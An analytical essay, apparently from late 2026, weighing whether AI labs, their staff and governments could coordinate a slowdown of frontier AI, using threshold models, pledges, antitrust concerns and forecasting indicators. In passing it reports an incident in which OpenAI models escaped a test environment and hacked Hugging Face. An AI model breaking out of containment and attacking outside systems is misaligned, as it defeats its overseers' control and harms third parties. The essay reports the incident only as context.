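A market price for the chance that at least one of four companies pauses can't be turned into a forecast that all four will pause unless the forecaster knows how much each company's choice depends on the others'. Suppose each company has a 10 percent chance of pausing in a given period. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one pauses is 34 percent, and the chance that all four do is 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000. If they always act together, both chances are 10 percent. How much the choices depend on each other is a question about the companies'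 thresholds, and the price contains almost no information about those.

One company's pause could also make its rivals less likely to pause. It might reassure them that restraint is safe, or it might give them two weeks to catch up. In 1939, the physicists at Columbia were willing to hold back their papers only until they learned that physicists in Paris would not hold back theirs.

Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked about a weak form of joint action, a commitment by the labs before 2026 to constrain the capabilities of their AI. The forecast was once 10 percent and later fell to 0.5 percent. By then, forecasters gave a single company's pause only 0.1 percent, so they thought it likelier that three or more companies would sign a statement than that one would pause. This makes sense if signing a statement is easier than pausing, and it is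 a reason not to treat signatures as evidence that any company will pause.

Forecasters give somewhat higher odds to a pledge by one company's leader. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027* stood at 10 percent with 96 forecasters, down from 22 percent with 47 in October 2025. The site lists highly visible incidents as the main factor that could raise the forecast and a lack of incentives as one factor keeping it low.

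After the first pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries. Forlini connects this remark to a public letter that safety experts had signed that summer. A forecast of whether such coordination will happen would have to estimate the chance that one company's pause will cause a second company to pause, which none of these questions covered.

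## The current case: a coalition to slow frontier AI and norms among its developers

OpenAI needed nobody else's agreement for its two pauses in 2026, but a coalition to slow frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time) would need several parties to each hold back because the others do.

Forecasters need to specify which of three events they are predicting, because the events could happen years apart or not at all. The staff who build the models could strike, and would cross the threshold when enough of them refused to work on new capabilities that training slowed, whatever their managers wanted. The companies could slow down jointly, each on the understanding that its rivals were doing the same. Governments, in practice including at least those of the United States and China, could agree to limit the pace of development and provide for inspections.

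Each company may be willing to slow down only if nearly all the others do. Suppose each of four companies will slow down only if the other three do. If only one or two slow down, no others will join them. The critical mass is three out of four, so a small group can't start a cascade. But if all four could commit at the same moment, the slowdown would be stable. The physicists of 1939 were in much the same position.

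### From the 2023 letter to a claimed tipping point

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), instead says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later models, so researchers could not have used the extra time well. Both explanations may be right, but only Amodei's implies that the obstacle has since gone away.

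On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause across the world. In a statement that Felstead quotes, it said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A credible pause would need well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. It would also need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic added that pausing alone would only change who was in the lead.

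The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The statement warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that companies and countries were under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

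*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories on the day of publication. The count soon reached 1,171, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put it above 1,200 by the afternoon of 29 July. IFP, another think tank, later put it at over 1,300, so nearly nine tenths of the signatories had signed by the end of the first day. If the public count had set off a cascade, most of them would have signed after that. A cascade could still have happened inside the companies while the statement circulated privately, but it cannot be detected from the published numbers.

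On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* made the boldest claim about timing when it said that momentum for a pause or a pacing mechanism had reached "a historic tipping point".

### What followed the July claim

The main events between then and early December were these:

- 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay calling for slower progress. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all back it within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
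- 18 September: four paying subscribers sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over this alleged agreement, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.
- September and October: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, warning of human extinction, and David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, leaves too. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publishes *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.
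- 29 September: six companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- November: President Trump and President Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen. Trump says they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gives no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.
- 24 November: Axios reports, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that some insiders want training to stop and others think the problems fixable.
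- 30 November: Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model until at least January, and OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence.
- 3 December: the White House says the six companies will hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters.

Axios did not say in July what had tipped or by when the results would show. If it meant public support among the industry's leaders, the claim has held up well. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter but had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the September essay appeared.

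If Axios meant that a coalition was about to form, the claim has not come true. By 5 December, 128 days later, there had been no strike, no joint slowdown and no agreement between states on the pace of AI. In the three scientific moratoria that worked, participants agreed within about three months of the leading people deciding to act. Twelve weeks had passed since the four leaders spoke up in September. AI companies have far more at stake than those scientists did, so a longer wait doesn't prove the effort has failed.

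It is also unclear how much the leaders were influencing one another. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. His rivals could see both for themselves. Altman had told *Fortune* the day before the essay that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. Some of the leaders might have said much the same without one another's influence, even though the nine-hour sequence looks like a cascade.

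### Having the option to slow and being willing to use it

Most of the support in July was for having the option to slow down. Nolan notes that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her "they don't want a pause". Some supporters wanted more than an option, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

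Support for "pacing" is hard to measure because people with quite different plans can all support it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the word to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified level of capability. For Amodei, it means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are, without halting training. By late November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), while still arguing for a slower pace. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to count him as either a supporter of a pause or an opponent of slowing down.

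A better question would include a condition, a date and what the person would give up. For example, would a researcher stop working on new capabilities on 1 March, without pay, if half of their peers at each leading company did the same? The answer would at least reflect the researcher's willingness to act, though it would still be a guess about an unfamiliar situation.

Companies have so far given up little compared with what their leaders say is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, or about a ninth of a year. It has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). If a company trained such a model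 every four months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 12 percent.

### What each indicator can tell a forecaster

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the July statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Employees take little risk in signing something their company supports, so a long list of signatories could overstate their readiness to strike. The senior signatories are more informative about what the companies might do, since a chief scientist has some power to delay a training run.

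Resignations show how strongly a few people object, and a single departure can attract attention without slowing anything. Resignations may even make a strike less likely, because the people who leave are probably those who would have walked out first. Granovetter's riot doesn't start if the person with a threshold of zero is absent. Bengio's advice could therefore weaken opposition inside the companies if a few dozen people follow it, though it would slow training directly if most of an important team did.

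Statements of the form "we will if they will" come closest to revealing a company's threshold. But Anthropic's statement has not yet obliged it to act, because nobody can verify that rivals have stopped, and a company can safely promise a great deal if it expects the condition never to be met. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit cite the July statement and the September exchange as evidence of an illegal agreement, so lawyers may advise executives to say less. A forecaster might then see fewer such statements just as the companies became more willing to act.

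An act is more convincing when a company gives something up, but it can still mislead about a coalition if the company had its own reasons for it. Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the quality of its alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, which is a different sacrifice because a company can keep training and using models it doesn't release. OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which supports the general idea by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but is not a second delay.

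A conditional promise can take effect only if there are tools to verify that its condition has been met. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. This may not signal a coming slowdown, because the evaluators are also useful to a company that has no intention of slowing down. They also reveal nothing about a rival that doesn't admit them, or about laboratories in China.

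Antitrust permission is needed because American law treats most agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reason. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme in which one model's failure in a test for dangerous capabilities leads its developer, and then the others, to pause related work until they have made it safe. Felstead compares the versions:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, but also no assurance that rivals will stop.
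- If the companies sign contracts with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failure still holds back the others' products.
- If they formally agree to pause, a court might condemn the agreement without considering its safety benefits.
- If the law requires them to pause, the problem largely disappears.

The commitments and checks that would make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement. By October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). An exemption would not prove that a slowdown is coming, since companies could obtain it and never use it.

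Government positions show what officials are prepared to support in public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the September accord as a one-page pact that leaves companies to police themselves. It provides for outside evaluators and board oversight, and refers only vaguely to future laws. On the same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Despite the word "safety" in the headlines, the pact was not a step towards slowing down. The contacts with China, including a hotline for reporting incidents, are also more about managing accidents than limiting speed.

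Public opinion affects governments mostly through elections. Berkowitz reports that data centres are unpopular, that people are panicking about doom scenarios, and that legislators had noticed before the November midterms. This kind of alarm often follows an incident and may fade. People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may not be willing to accept the downsides of a slowdown, so a forecaster would need polls that mention those downsides.

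| Indicator | Whose threshold | Early December 2026 | What would count as near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Staff | Over 1,300 asked for an option | Verified promises to stop work from most of the people who run large training runs |
| Resignations | Staff | A few prominent ones | Enough departures from one team to delay a model |
| "We will if they will" | Companies | A conditional statement from Anthropic, general support from rivals | Every company near the frontier names the same trigger, limit and inspector |
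| Costly acts | Companies | Separate pauses or delays at OpenAI and Anthropic | A second company slows down and gives the first one's restraint as a reason |
| Verification | Companies, governments | Evaluators at Anthropic, auditors due at six companies | Inspectors can confirm what rivals are training, including in China |
| Antitrust permission | Companies | A lawsuit and a hostile response to the exemption request | Written clearance, or a law, that covers limits on pace |
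| Government positions | Governments | A voluntary accord and talks with China | A US–China draft that contains a limit and a way to check it |
| Public opinion | Governments | Widespread alarm | Lasting majorities that accept the costs, and legislators who vote accordingly |

The descriptions in the last column are judgements, since there is no earlier AI coalition to calibrate them against. None of the eight indicators had reached the level described there by 5 December. The costly acts indicator may be the closest, because two companies have now slowed down and only the link between their decisions is missing.

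A voluntary joint slowdown needs willingness, verification and legal permission at the same time, so a forecaster can't just count how many indicators are moving in the right direction. If each had a 50 percent chance of being in place within a year, and they were independent, the chance of having all three would be 12.5 percent. They are probably not independent, though. A law requiring companies to slow down would supply the permission, would probably pay for the verification, and would make willingness much less important.

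### Changing norms without an agreement

Developers can change what they consider normal practice without any agreement between companies. In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic tries to bring this about. When people choose a job there because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has a stake in being believed, but the mechanism is plausible where companies compete for a small number of researchers.

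Commitments to outside oversight have spread quickly. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and 17 days later six companies signed an accord that called for outside evaluators. This doesn't show that Anthropic started a cascade, because the president had brought the companies together and asked them all to sign. An outside evaluator may also get much less access than an embedded one.

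Norms about speed have changed less. Four leaders now say in public that AI should develop more slowly, a position held mostly by outsiders in 2023. But Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment. The evidence for a new norm would be better if companies that had never promised to wait did so anyway, those that refused lost recruits or customers, and the practice outlasted the current alarm.

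A new norm can help a coalition or replace it. Evaluators already inside a company could later check that it was keeping to a joint slowdown. But with a norm in place, companies and officials may feel they have done enough. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" by signing the accord, while Amodei called it only "a start".

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In that respect the statement worked like the poll in Andreoni's experiment, but it set no date for acting.

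### A pledge that depends on other pledges

A May 2026 proposal, partly inspired by scientists' restraint over mirror life, would help AI researchers act together. An anonymous survey would first ask them under what conditions they would stop work. They could then pledge to leave capabilities research for at least a set number of months if enough of their peers across the frontier labs made the same pledge. Taking leave, walking out, or coming to work but doing only safety research would all count. A website would show how many people had pledged at each company, with the companies' names hidden.

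In Granovetter's altered crowd of 100, the riot stops at one person because nobody has a threshold of 1. Conditional pledges might solve this problem. Suppose that everyone can pledge to act once 50 people have pledged. The 50 people with thresholds of 49 or less can sign safely, because each will act alongside 49 others. Their pledges trigger the action, and the remaining 50 people then join one by one. Nobody has to act first, so the missing threshold of 1 no longer stops the others from joining. In general, a trigger of T can be met if at least T people have thresholds below T.

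The tally would be more useful to a forecaster than any petition because it would show how many more pledges were needed to reach a stated trigger. The date of reaching it would still be uncertain, since the most willing people would probably sign first and the rest more slowly. The tally would also act as a published forecast and change participation. If the trigger were 1,000 pledges, a count of 700 might encourage people to join, while a count of 40 after six months could persuade them the effort was hopeless.

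The proposal leaves several problems unsolved:

- The organisers would have to verify that pledgers really work at these companies. The proposal found no risk-free way to check a work email address. Without a check, outsiders could inflate the tally.
- Pledgers could lose their jobs. Foreign researchers on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Hiding their names until the trigger is met would protect them only until they had to act.
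- Important companies might be missing. The suggested list includes Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, whose staff could face worse than dismissal, and researchers in the West might not join without them. One reader estimated that developers outside the leading group were only two to five months behind, so a year-long strike would also need people at companies such as xAI.
- Nothing would force pledgers to stop work when the trigger was met. The tally would measure promises, and some people would probably back out.
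- Hiding the companies' names would make the tally harder to interpret. A total of 1,000 with nobody from the leading laboratory would mean much less than the same total with half of its training team.

A trigger that seemed sufficient in May 2026 could also be too low a year later, because a strike by the same number of people will delay research less as AI does more of it. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code.

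### Competition, investment and distrust of China

Many people think that no amount of momentum will produce a coalition. Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing whether or not its rivals slow down, so it has no threshold at which a cascade would lead it to slow down too. Anthropic's conditional statement describes a different situation, in which it would prefer to slow down if the others verifiably did. A forecast depends more on which description is right than on the number of signatures, and a public promise can't show which one is.

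The financial pressure is enormous. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of Americans' wealth is in those shares. Anthropic plans to go public at a valuation above $2 trillion. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges were already worrying some of the companies' customers.

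Critics also doubt the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the call to slow down came from the company that was in the lead and preparing to sell shares, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise their proposals were just a bid for rules that would favour them. Their later pauses and delays partly meet his challenge, but they don't show that either company would accept a long slowdown if it meant losing the lead.

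China is probably the hardest obstacle. Anthropic has argued that democracies must stay ahead in AI. Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed more. In September, Berkowitz saw no comparable change in attitude in China.

A counterargument is that thresholds depend on circumstances that governments can change. If a law made all American companies slow down equally, none of them would lose ground to the others. The US government has already acted abruptly, using export controls in the summer of 2026 to make Anthropic suspend two of its models for several weeks. AI Futures Project suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, and a slowdown shorter than the American lead over China would not need China's agreement.

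A longer slowdown would need China to take part. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if verification is difficult, that is a reason to start work on it early. This is a good argument, but it also implies that an agreement between states is not close, because the tools for verifying one don't yet exist.

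The case against a coalition is therefore strongest for a long, worldwide slowdown and weakest for a short one within the United States. The American version may get a first test in January, when Anthropic could resume training. If another leading company has by then delayed a model and cited Anthropic's delay as a reason, that will be the first clear sign that restraint is spreading between companies. If Anthropic resumes and no other company has followed, its delay will not have started a cascade.
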